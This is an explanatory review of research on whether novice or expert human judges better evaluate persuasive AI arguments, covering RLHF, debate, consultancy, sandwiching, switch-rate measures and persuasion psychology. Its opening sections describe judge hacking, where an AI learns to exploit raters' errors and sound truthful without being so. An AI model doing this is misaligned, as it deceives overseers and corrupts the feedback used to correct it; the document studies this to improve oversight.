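# Novices and experts as judges of persuasive AI arguments

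## Who oversees AI, and what it means to be persuaded

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system produces, either to train the system or to decide whether anyone should act on its output. The overseer, or judge, is the person who decides whether the AI's answer or argument is right. Examples include a programmer who approves code that an AI wrote, a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis before treating a patient, and a contractor who compares two chatbot replies for an AI company. In a growing number of cases, the AI has more knowledge of the subject than the overseer does and can argue for its answer at length. It is therefore unclear whether overseers should be people who know the field or people who come to it without a settled view.

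### Why AI developers depend on human judgment

The best-known use of human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several replies to the same request, and people score or rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model until the reward model scores its replies highly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe how human judgment also enters before and after RLHF, from the choice of training data to audits of AI systems and supervision of them in use.

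This procedure does not check whether the raters were right. Random slips may average out over many ratings, but if raters keep making the same mistake, training rewards the AI for whatever produces it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that where raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. The result is *judge hacking*, in which an AI learns through training to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors.

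The problem grows as the knowledge gap between model and rater widens. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines the problem as one in which the model has more domain knowledge than its raters. It gives the example of code, where a rater reading a program often cannot tell whether or how it will run. Voudouris and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision; others include biased judgment and limited attention. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that, for research tasks whose results are hard to grade, human approval does not indicate correctness, so training directly on that approval will not be enough.

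### Domain knowledge and the traits that travel with it

An expert is a judge with training and experience in the domain of the question, and a novice is a judge with neither, however capable otherwise. Both terms are relative to the question, so a physicist is a novice on most questions in organic chemistry.

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, offers a way to measure how far ability can stand in for knowledge. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), its makers hoped it would allow realistic experiments on supervising AI systems that surpass people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field managed 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted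 access to the web. Guessing would yield 25%. These results compare experts and novices directly, but only on their own answers, since no AI presented arguments to either group. The experts also made mistakes, missing about a third of the questions, or a quarter after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

Domain knowledge tends to come bundled with three other traits, and experimenters often vary one of the four and report on another.

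Prior belief is the answer a judge favours before hearing the AI, along with the judge's confidence in it. Experts usually have a prior belief, but novices often do too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts and sorted them by whether their initial view of a scientific topic was true or false, for instance whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. Because both groups were novices, a difference between them is an effect of prior belief, not expertise.

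Confidence also doesn't always match competence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured the gap by asking participants how many answers they thought they had got right and subtracting the number they had actually got right. A judge who greatly overestimates their score may resist an AI's correction as firmly as an expert would, but with less reason.

Judges also differ in their general skill at judging arguments. Michael and colleagues drew most of their judges from a university debating team and had them decide questions about short stories they had not read. Because the stories were fictional, the judges had almost nothing to go on beforehand, and in 91% of debates they started between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. They were therefore novices on the subject but practised arguers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues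 (2026) found that a related disposition mattered: the people who best resisted an AI's persuasion scored high on "need for cognition", a taste for effortful thinking, which does not guarantee knowledge of the subject being argued.

Few experiments have shown the same AI arguments to both novices and experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice and found that 20 of them relied on lay people or crowd workers. Much of the evidence on how novices and experts differ therefore rests on proxies for expertise, such as confidence or starting accuracy, or on results for only one group.

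### Impartial or exploitable

On one view, novices are fairer judges than experts because they have no position to defend. An expert already has an opinion, and perhaps a professional stake in it, and can find reasons to dismiss a sound argument for the other side. Some evidence supports this view, but it is thin. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who began less confident gained about four percentage points more in accuracy from reading a debate than judges who began more confident. The difference was not statistically significant, and because all the judges were non-experts, confidence served only as a proxy for expertise. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that made people's use of AI advice worse, but they base this on a single study.

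The opposite view is that novices are easy to mislead. A novice who cannot check the claims in a technical argument has to judge it by tone, fluency and apparent authority. AISI notes that such surface features do help laypeople judge human experts, and asks whether comparable signals exist for AI. Any such signals might not stay reliable, because if raters reward a confident and crisp manner, training will produce it in false answers as readily as in true ones. Raees and Papangelis also report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI advice as the task becomes more complex, which is also when the advice is hardest to check.

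The *truth advantage* is the extra success an arguer has when the answer argued for is true. Openness serves a novice well if this advantage holds even when the novice cannot verify the answer; otherwise it only makes the novice easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues, whose first experiment tested psychology undergraduates on puzzles in physics, probability and logic, found limited evidence of a truth advantage across their four experiments. It appeared only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. This is evidence on one group, but it counts somewhat against the hope that uncommitted people will be drawn to the truth.

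Both views could be true, however. A novice might accept more of an AI's good corrections than an expert does, and also more of its errors. Older research on human persuasion gives reasons to expect either effect. To test for them, an experimenter has to control which answer the AI argues for and record what the judge believed beforehand.

### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

In a debate, two AIs (or people) argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Each debater has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge need not find them alone but must still recognise them once they are pointed out. The scheme assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

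In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues assigned the wrong answer half the time. They intended this as a worst-case version of RLHF, deliberately building in dishonesty that might otherwise arise unnoticed. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) favors this kind of baseline, on the grounds that forcing an adviser to defend a falsehood makes consultancy look weaker than it has to be.

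Sandwiching addresses a different problem, which is how to tell whether oversight has worked when nobody present knows the answer. Non-experts use a model to reach answers, and experts then grade those answers. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, hence the name. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues carried out the first tests a year later. Because the experts do not judge the AI arguments that the non-experts saw, the design by itself cannot show whether experts would have judged them better.

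### Persuaded or fooled

A judge who switches to the answer the AI argues for has been persuaded, but has been fooled only if that answer is false. Many measures of persuasion do not separate the two.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges regardless of the truth. They generated AI debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing that later arguments kept returning to. Across 369 participants recruited online, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the added rhetoric. The size of this shift may not be typical, since the researchers kept only rewritten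 debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and the study provides no evidence about experts.

Counting how many people change their answers can mislead, because the format that changes more answers can leave people less accurate. Carro and colleagues had 80 people question a single consultant, and 34 of them changed their answer. Of the 41 who began right, 18 ended wrong, and of the 39 who began wrong, 16 ended right. Accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 49%. Another 92 people read a debate instead, and only 23 changed their answer, mostly from wrong to right. Of the 38 who began right, 4 ended wrong, and of the 54 who began wrong, 19 ended right. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Confidence rose more after consultancy (16 points) than after debate (10 points).

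Those figures mix sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth with sessions in which it argued against it. Separating them gives two rates. The *harmful switch rate* is how often a judge who starts right ends wrong after the AI argues for the wrong answer. The *helpful switch rate* is how often a judge who starts wrong ends right after the AI argues for the right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses nearly the same measures under different names. It sorts the cases in which judge and AI disagree into four outcomes, by which of them was right and whether the judge gave way, and builds two measures from them. "Relative AI reliance" corresponds to the helpful switch rate, and "relative self-reliance" to one minus the harmful switch rate.

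A judge's rates of harmful and beneficial switching mean little separately. A stubborn judge might give way one time in ten, whatever the AI argues, while a discerning judge gives way to eight in ten good corrections and one in ten bad ones. Their harmful switch rates are identical, so they would look equally good in a study where the AI argued only for falsehoods. In a study where the AI was always right, the discerning judge would look no better than a credulous one who gives way to eight in ten arguments of any kind.

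A third measure, the *catch rate*, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the judge ends up rejecting. Unlike the switch rates, it includes cases where the judge and the AI start with the same wrong answer. It also needs to be read alongside a second measure, since a judge who rejected everything would catch every error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice; with another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. Someone who looked only at how much correct advice people followed would prefer the second interface, and someone who looked only at errors caught would prefer the first. The study interprets these results as showing that the interfaces changed how often people went along with the AI, but not how well they could tell good advice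 from bad.

All this requires asking judges for an answer before they hear the AI, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Asking first may distort the results for novices in particular, because a person with no view who is pressed to state one may begin to defend it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. A judge answers each question first, then hears the AI argue for its answer. Judges keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Their initial answers are independent of the AI's, so they are no more likely to be wrong on the questions it gets wrong. The novice starts 50% right, with a helpful switch rate of 0.8 and a harmful switch rate of 0.7. The expert starts 80% right, with rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The novice is therefore more open to correction and also easier to mislead, which is consistent with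 both predictions.

The novice starts with the right answer on 40 of the 80 questions the AI gets right, and keeps it. The AI's argument persuades the novice to switch to the right answer on 32 of the other 40, so the novice gets 72 of the 80 right. The novice also starts with the right answer on 10 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, but the AI persuades the novice to abandon it on 7 of them, leaving 3 right. On the remaining 10, the novice starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. The novice ends with 75 correct answers and has caught 3 of the AI's 20 errors.

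On the 80 questions the AI answers correctly, the expert starts right on 64 and accepts correction on half of the other 16, so the expert also ends with 72 correct. On the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, the expert starts right on 16 and gives up 3.2 of those answers on average, which leaves 12.8 errors caught. The expert ends with 84.8 correct answers in total, and the expert's entire lead comes from the questions the AI gets wrong.

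Now let the AI improve to 95 right out of 100 while the judges stay as they were.

| | Novice | Expert | Always deferring to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80: final answers correct | 75 | 84.8 | 80 |
| AI right on 80: errors caught, of 20 | 3 | 12.8 | 0 |
| AI right on 95: final answers correct | 86.25 | 88.7 | 95 |
| AI right on 95: errors caught, of 5 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0 |

The expert's lead over the novice in overall accuracy shrinks from 9.8 points to less than 2.5, and a judge who always agrees with the AI is now more accurate than both. The expert still rejects the same 64% of the AI's errors as before, the novice 15%, and the judge who always agrees rejects none.

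If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the judge's starting accuracy is *p*, the helpful switch rate is *h* and the harmful switch rate is *d*, then the judge's final accuracy is *a*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)*p*(1 − *d*). The catch rate is *p*(1 − *d*), which does not depend on *a*. With these figures, deferring to the AI beats the novice's own judgment once the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and beats the expert's once it is right more than about 86% of the time. A consultancy experiment that assigns the wrong answer half the time effectively sets *a* to 50%. The novice would then finish at 52.5% and the expert at 77%, a gap ten times as wide as when the AI is right 95% of the time. Two studies whose judges behave identically could therefore report very different benefits of expertise if the AI's accuracy differs between them.

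Which number matters depends on what the oversight is for. Someone who wants the most right answers from a very accurate AI may do best to accept what it says. Someone who is training the AI, or guarding against a rare and costly failure, gets no help from a judge who always agrees, because that judge's approval doesn't show which answers were wrong. In the first case above, where the AI is right on 80 answers and wrong on 20, the novice's verdicts would reward 17 of the errors and the expert's about 7.

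The example may overstate how many of the AI's errors the expert would catch, because it assumes that those errors fall on questions no harder for the expert than the rest. People and AI may well find the same questions hard. If the expert started with the right answer on only half of the AI's 20 errors, the number caught would fall from 12.8 to 8. The switch rates are also unlikely to stay the same as the AI improves, since a more capable system can presumably make a better case for a wrong answer. And it is harder to stay alert for errors when there are 5 in every 100 answers than when there are 20, a difficulty AISI raises about human auditors who review work that is nearly all fine.

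## What research on human persuasion predicts about prior knowledge

Psychologists and political scientists have long studied whether well-informed people are easier or harder to persuade. Their research provides only indirect evidence about people overseeing AI. The messages came from people, the topics were mostly political, and the experimenters usually measured whether opinions changed, since there was often no correct answer. But the research offers several explanations of how knowledge affects persuasion, and they disagree about how novices and experts would respond to an AI.

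### Taking a message in and yielding to it

People rarely change their minds because of an argument they could not follow. The psychologist William McGuire built a model on this point in 1968, and the political scientist John Zaller made it the core of his 1992 book on public opinion, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this reception-acceptance model, a person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then has to yield to it. The chance of a change of mind is the product of the two:

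P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding after reception)

Knowledge makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) explains Zaller's reasoning about acceptance. Well-informed people can see how a message bears on the values they already hold, so they know when to reject it. People who know less may accept a message that conflicts with their views because they do not notice the conflict.

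The table gives invented figures for one message and three listeners. Its last column assumes that all three take in the message as well as the most knowledgeable listener does.

| Knowledge | Reception | Yielding | Change of mind | Change of mind if reception is 0.9 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

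In the fourth column, the person with middling knowledge is the easiest to persuade. This result follows from the figures chosen, not from the model itself. Persuasion rises between low and middling knowledge because reception doubles while yielding falls by a quarter. It drops between middling and high knowledge because reception grows by half while yielding falls by two-thirds.

The last column shows what an AI that explains everything clearly could do. The novice goes from fairly safe to the most persuadable of the three, because the novice had been protected by not following the argument. A simple formula suggests that the explanation need not be very good to have this effect. Let knowledge *k* run from 0 to 1, let yielding be 1 − *k*, and let reception be *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*, where *c* is the chance that someone with no knowledge takes the message in. Persuadability is yielding times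 reception. When *c* is 0, the most persuadable person has *k* = 0.5. That value falls as *c* grows, and once *c* reaches 0.5 the most persuadable person is the one who knows nothing.

This would happen in practice only if novices had not changed their minds because they didn't understand the argument. If they already defer to an AI they cannot follow, a clearer explanation makes little difference. The explanation must also not teach them enough to find fault with it. With the figures in the table, yielding among novices would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.27 before the clear version persuaded fewer of them than the obscure one. A good tutor might achieve that by laying out the objections, but an adviser arguing for an assigned answer would leave them out, and in a debate it would be up to the opponent to raise them.

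The evidence for the model is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception rose with political awareness, as the model predicts. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The model also predicts that resistance rises with awareness, but among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely to form an opinion that matched their existing leanings. The researchers suggest that when an issue is hotly debated, anyone who hears the parties can connect the arguments to their own values. If so, hearing an opposing speaker may give novices some of the resistance that experts already have.

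In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defends the core of the model but concedes that he overstated how much of public opinion it explains. He was troubled partly by Gabriel Lenz's evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. AI persuasion experiments could have the same weakness if they record what people say after a conversation and not what they would act on.

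### Knowledge as a means of weighing arguments

The reception-acceptance model treats knowledge mainly as a source of resistance to persuasion and does not distinguish stubborn listeners from discerning ones. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, looked for that difference. They compared people according to how much information about an issue they could recall, and gave them high- or low-quality arguments in longer or shorter messages. Knowledgeable people found the good arguments more persuasive than the poor ones, while the least knowledgeable were persuaded more by longer messages.

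Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe length as one of several cues that people rely on when they cannot or do not want to think a topic through. Other cues are the speaker's credentials, the speaker's group and the audience's reaction. Such cues often work well enough between people, because a person usually needs some knowledge to produce ten arguments for a position. A language model can easily produce ten for either side. Liu and colleagues shifted lay judges' verdicts on AI debates by making several changes to the debates, including adding length.

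Wood and colleagues compared more and less knowledgeable people directly, and their result is the best support in this older literature for preferring experts as judges. Their knowledgeable participants responded to how valid the arguments seemed, so knowledge protects experts from a persuasive AI only to the extent that arguments for false answers seem less valid to them. A capable AI may be able to write an argument for a false answer that seems valid even to a specialist.

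People can also use their knowledge to defend what they already think. In *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996) found that well-informed people with intense feelings about an issue judged a message in line with their existing views, while well-informed people without such feelings were more even-handed. By this account, a chemist with no stake in a question would make a good overseer, but one whose own theory the AI has just contradicted might be worse than a novice, because the chemist knows more that could be used in a rebuttal.

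### Defending a prior belief

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it does not. Each side rated the study that agreed with it as the better research and reported that its views had grown stronger. Psychologists call the first effect biased assimilation and the second attitude polarisation.

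Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that people search their memory for material to undermine arguments that contradict their beliefs, but examine welcome arguments more briefly. Two experiments supported this idea. If it is right, experts should be especially good at dismissing unwelcome arguments, since they have more knowledge to search. This extra scrutiny would lower the harmful switch rate when the expert is correct and the AI argues for the wrong answer, but it would also lower the helpful switch rate when the expert is wrong.

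The evidence for polarisation is weaker than the evidence for biased assimilation. Lord and his colleagues asked participants how much their views had changed, which is a weaker measure than comparing their views before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no general backlash. People who disliked the evidence still tended to move a little in its direction. An AI that argues for the truth is therefore unlikely to drive a mistaken expert further from it, although it may move the expert too little.

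A stronger claim is that skill at reasoning makes bias worse. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested it in a 2017 study of "motivated numeracy". Participants read a small table of results and had to compare proportions to work out what it implied, because the raw counts suggested the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numerical skill helped mostly when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most about what the figures showed.

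Later tests have not supported this well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but it found no good evidence that numeracy increased this tendency as the theory predicts. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Numeracy is also a general skill, and at best a proxy for expertise. These findings therefore give little reason to reject overseers for being highly capable.

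Experts may ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites an experiment by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The experiment compared experts and novices directly, but the advice came without any argument that an expert could have assessed. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

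### Choosing between two speakers

In a debate, the listener hears two opposing speakers instead of a single message. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analysed this situation for human specialists in *Experts*. He considers a novice who has no opinion on the subject, or none firm enough to use, and lists five kinds of evidence that could still justify trusting one speaker over the other: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

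When both speakers are copies of the same model, three of the five sources of evidence don't help a novice choose between them. The copies share a developer, test results and a history of past answers, and each is trying to win for its assigned side. Credentials, interests and track record may help the novice decide whether to listen to the model at all, but to choose between the copies, the novice has only the arguments and whatever other advisers say.

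Goldman doubts that novices can get far by judging the arguments directly, because many of the premises are specialist claims they cannot check. He has more hope for an indirect sign he calls dialectical superiority. If one speaker answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, a novice who cannot assess any of the rebuttals can still infer that the first speaker probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a weaker sign, since training and practice can produce them without knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that dialectical superiority is hardly any better, because a layperson can recognise only rebuttals that sound convincing, and a well-prepared advocate for a false view will have plenty of those.

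Levy's objection is stronger when the speakers are AIs, because a language model can nearly always produce something in the form of a rebuttal. The indirect route then works only if the content of the replies reveals which side is weaker. That can happen when part of the dispute depends on something a novice can check, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether a speaker has contradicted an earlier statement. Goldman calls such statements exoteric, and calls those that only specialists can assess esoteric.

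Consulting more advisers helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose an adviser endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, so a novice who began at 50% should move to 80%. A second, equally reliable adviser who errs independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, bringing the novice to 94%. A follower who would have agreed with the first adviser whether or not the claim was true adds no evidence, so the novice should stay at 80%. Ten copies of one model may be closer to ten followers than to ten advisers. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

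*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more common. If each adviser is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the three disagree on 48% of questions. With five advisers, the figures are 94% and 67%. A novice who takes any disagreement as a sign of trouble would therefore trust the larger, more reliable panel less.

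Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. For example, anyone in Santa Fe on the predicted day can see whether an astronomer was right about an eclipse. This test suits AI systems better than people, since a developer can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon. But the record covers only questions that somebody can check, and overseers most need help with the ones that can't be checked. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one tested.

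More broadly, Levy argues that using any of these criteria well takes expertise. For example, judging whether agreement among scientists is suspiciously uniform requires knowing how much scientists in that field normally and properly rely on each other. He concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. If so, a novice who already trusts unreliable sources would extend that trust to an unreliable AI.

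### Federal judges and law students

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether experienced professionals stick to the relevant material better than beginners do, using 31 United States federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools. Each participant read the file of a real war crimes appeal, with briefs from both sides, and decided whether to uphold the conviction. The legal question was whether someone who aids an army that commits crimes can be convicted only if they directed the aid specifically towards those crimes. Half the participants received an earlier decision that required this, which favoured the defendant, and half received one that rejected the requirement. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who was either remorseful and now working for reconciliation, or unrepentant and had mocked the tribunal.

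Judges and law students gave "diametrically opposed results", according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024). *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models, reproduces both groups' estimates. An unsympathetic defendant raised the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 35 percentage points, and the students' rate by about 1. A precedent favouring the defendant lowered the students' rate by 32 points. The estimate for judges was a 15-point rise, the opposite of what the precedent supported, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, according to *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*,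 the original report on the judges.

This is a direct comparison of more and less experienced people on the same arguments, although no AI was involved and the students were not complete novices. Its implications for expertise are open to dispute. A legal formalist, who thinks judges should apply the rules as they stand, would conclude that experience had made the professionals less disciplined. A legal realist would say that part of a judge's skill is knowing when a rule gives a bad result. Posner and Saran lean towards the realist reading because the formalist one implies that students would make better judges than judges do. But that argument assumes the value of experience, which is the point at issue. They also acknowledge that the case has no objectively correct outcome.

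Or the task may have been a poor test of the judges' expertise. *Experimental Investigation of Legal Reasoning and Judicial Decision-making*, an early summary of the project, describes the legal system as unknown to the judges, who had 55 minutes for the task. The precedent was not binding, and Posner and Saran note that remorse might be relevant to what the defendant had intended. Three of the 31 decisions contradicted the judge's own stated reasons, which suggests haste. The judges were closer to novices in this tribunal's law, though they had strong professional habits. A later experiment with judges, reported in *Judges in the lab* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), also found no clear effect of precedent, so chance in a small sample probably doesn't fully explain the result.

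Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, Kahan and colleagues asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to interpret statutes. The judges were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana, but only the public's answers followed their cultural values. Law students were nearly as biased as the public. Professional training may protect against some irrelevant influences, such as politics, but not others, such as sympathy for the defendant. An expert overseer could likewise resist an AI's political slant but be swayed by a different kind of appeal, and not mention that appeal when asked for reasons.

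### What these accounts predict for AI arguments

Each account makes a different prediction about the helpful and harmful switch rates, so an experiment that measures both can tell them apart.

| If this account is right | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation removes the novice's protection | Higher for novices | Higher for novices |
| Knowledge lets people weigh arguments | At least as high for experts | Lower for experts |
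| People defend what they already believe | Lower for confident judges, expert or not | Lower for confident judges, expert or not |
| Skilled reasoners defend their side better | Lower for skilled reasoners when the AI's answer is unwelcome | Lower for skilled reasoners when the AI's answer is unwelcome |

Only the second account implies that experts are better at telling good AI arguments from bad ones. The others concern how readily people change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this ability and this readiness as separate quantities in a model borrowed from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics about distinguishing signal from noise.

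Changing the AI's presentation while keeping its argument the same would further test these accounts. A clearer version should raise both switch rates among novices but hardly affect experts, who understood the original. If the findings of Wood and colleagues carry over, padding should sway novices more than experts. Studying confident novices could separate the effects of knowledge and confidence. They should resist an AI as firmly as experts do if people are simply defending their beliefs, but give way more easily if knowledge protects experts.

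A second AI arguing the other side should help novices more than experts, because experts can already supply many of the objections themselves. Questions that experts initially get wrong would be especially informative, because experts who can weigh arguments should accept a sound correction, while those defending a belief should hold out longer than an uncommitted novice. A study that recruits only complete beginners and specialists could miss the people most at risk. If the reception-acceptance model is right and the AI's explanations are not perfectly clear, these may be students, or professionals from a neighbouring field, who know enough to follow the argument but not enough to see its flaws.

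## Judges who have not read the story: debates over hidden texts

Experimenters can make a judge a novice by withholding a text. The debaters read a long story, and the judge has to answer a question about it without having read it. The best-known debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories.

### How the design works

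Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader got right with unlimited time. Of the four answer options, they gave one debater the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted the verbatim quotations, so the judge could rely on their wording, though not on the debater's choice of passage.

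In one debate, the question was why a Russian agent called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The first debater answered that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own. The second answered that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him as favouring "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge leaned 70% towards the second debater. The first debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. The judge noticed that this happened later in the story and that the second debater had not contested it, and finished 99% confident in the scapegoat answer, which was right. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge did not find the right one. The researchers picked this example to show the contrast, so it is not typical of every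 session.

The judge in this debate lacked information but had the concepts and skill needed to use it. Anyone can see what a planted invoice means, whereas a novice in organic chemistry may read the decisive passage of a paper and still not see what it proves. In Goldman's terms, the evidence in these debates is exoteric once somebody quotes it. The design therefore reproduces only one part of being a novice, the lack of information, which is probably the part that a debate can most easily remedy.

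An "expert" judge in these experiments is someone who has read the text, which is a proxy for expertise. The researchers did not show the same debates to human judges who had read the story, so nearly all the human evidence is about judges who had not.

### Short debates that did not help

The first tests used arguments written by people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for the right or wrong answer and pick supporting excerpts. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had passed a reading test. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

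Every judge had 90 seconds with the whole passage, so the text was not fully hidden. With the passage alone, judges answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option. Accuracy was 72% to 74% when judges also saw the excerpts, and 68% to 72% when they saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

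The writers in this experiment did not reply to each other, although replying is supposed to be the point of a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They recruited 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges with the passage and excerpts but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and the differences were not statistically significant. When the bonuses gave judges little reason to abstain, those who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong.

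These results count against the idea that hearing two sides is enough to help a novice. They are weaker evidence about novices who rely on the debaters for all their information, since these judges could skim the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges learned more from skimming than from the arguments.

### Longer debates between practised arguers

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read any of the story. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, all employees of New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Their hourly pay did not depend on their results, but they were ranked on a leaderboard. They learned the right answer after each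 session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people argued, debate beat consultancy by ten points, and judges decided in fewer rounds. The evidence for the ten-point difference is modest, with a p-value of 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for which judges took part, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also added consultancy and the AI sessions months after the human debates had begun, so participants had different amounts of practice.

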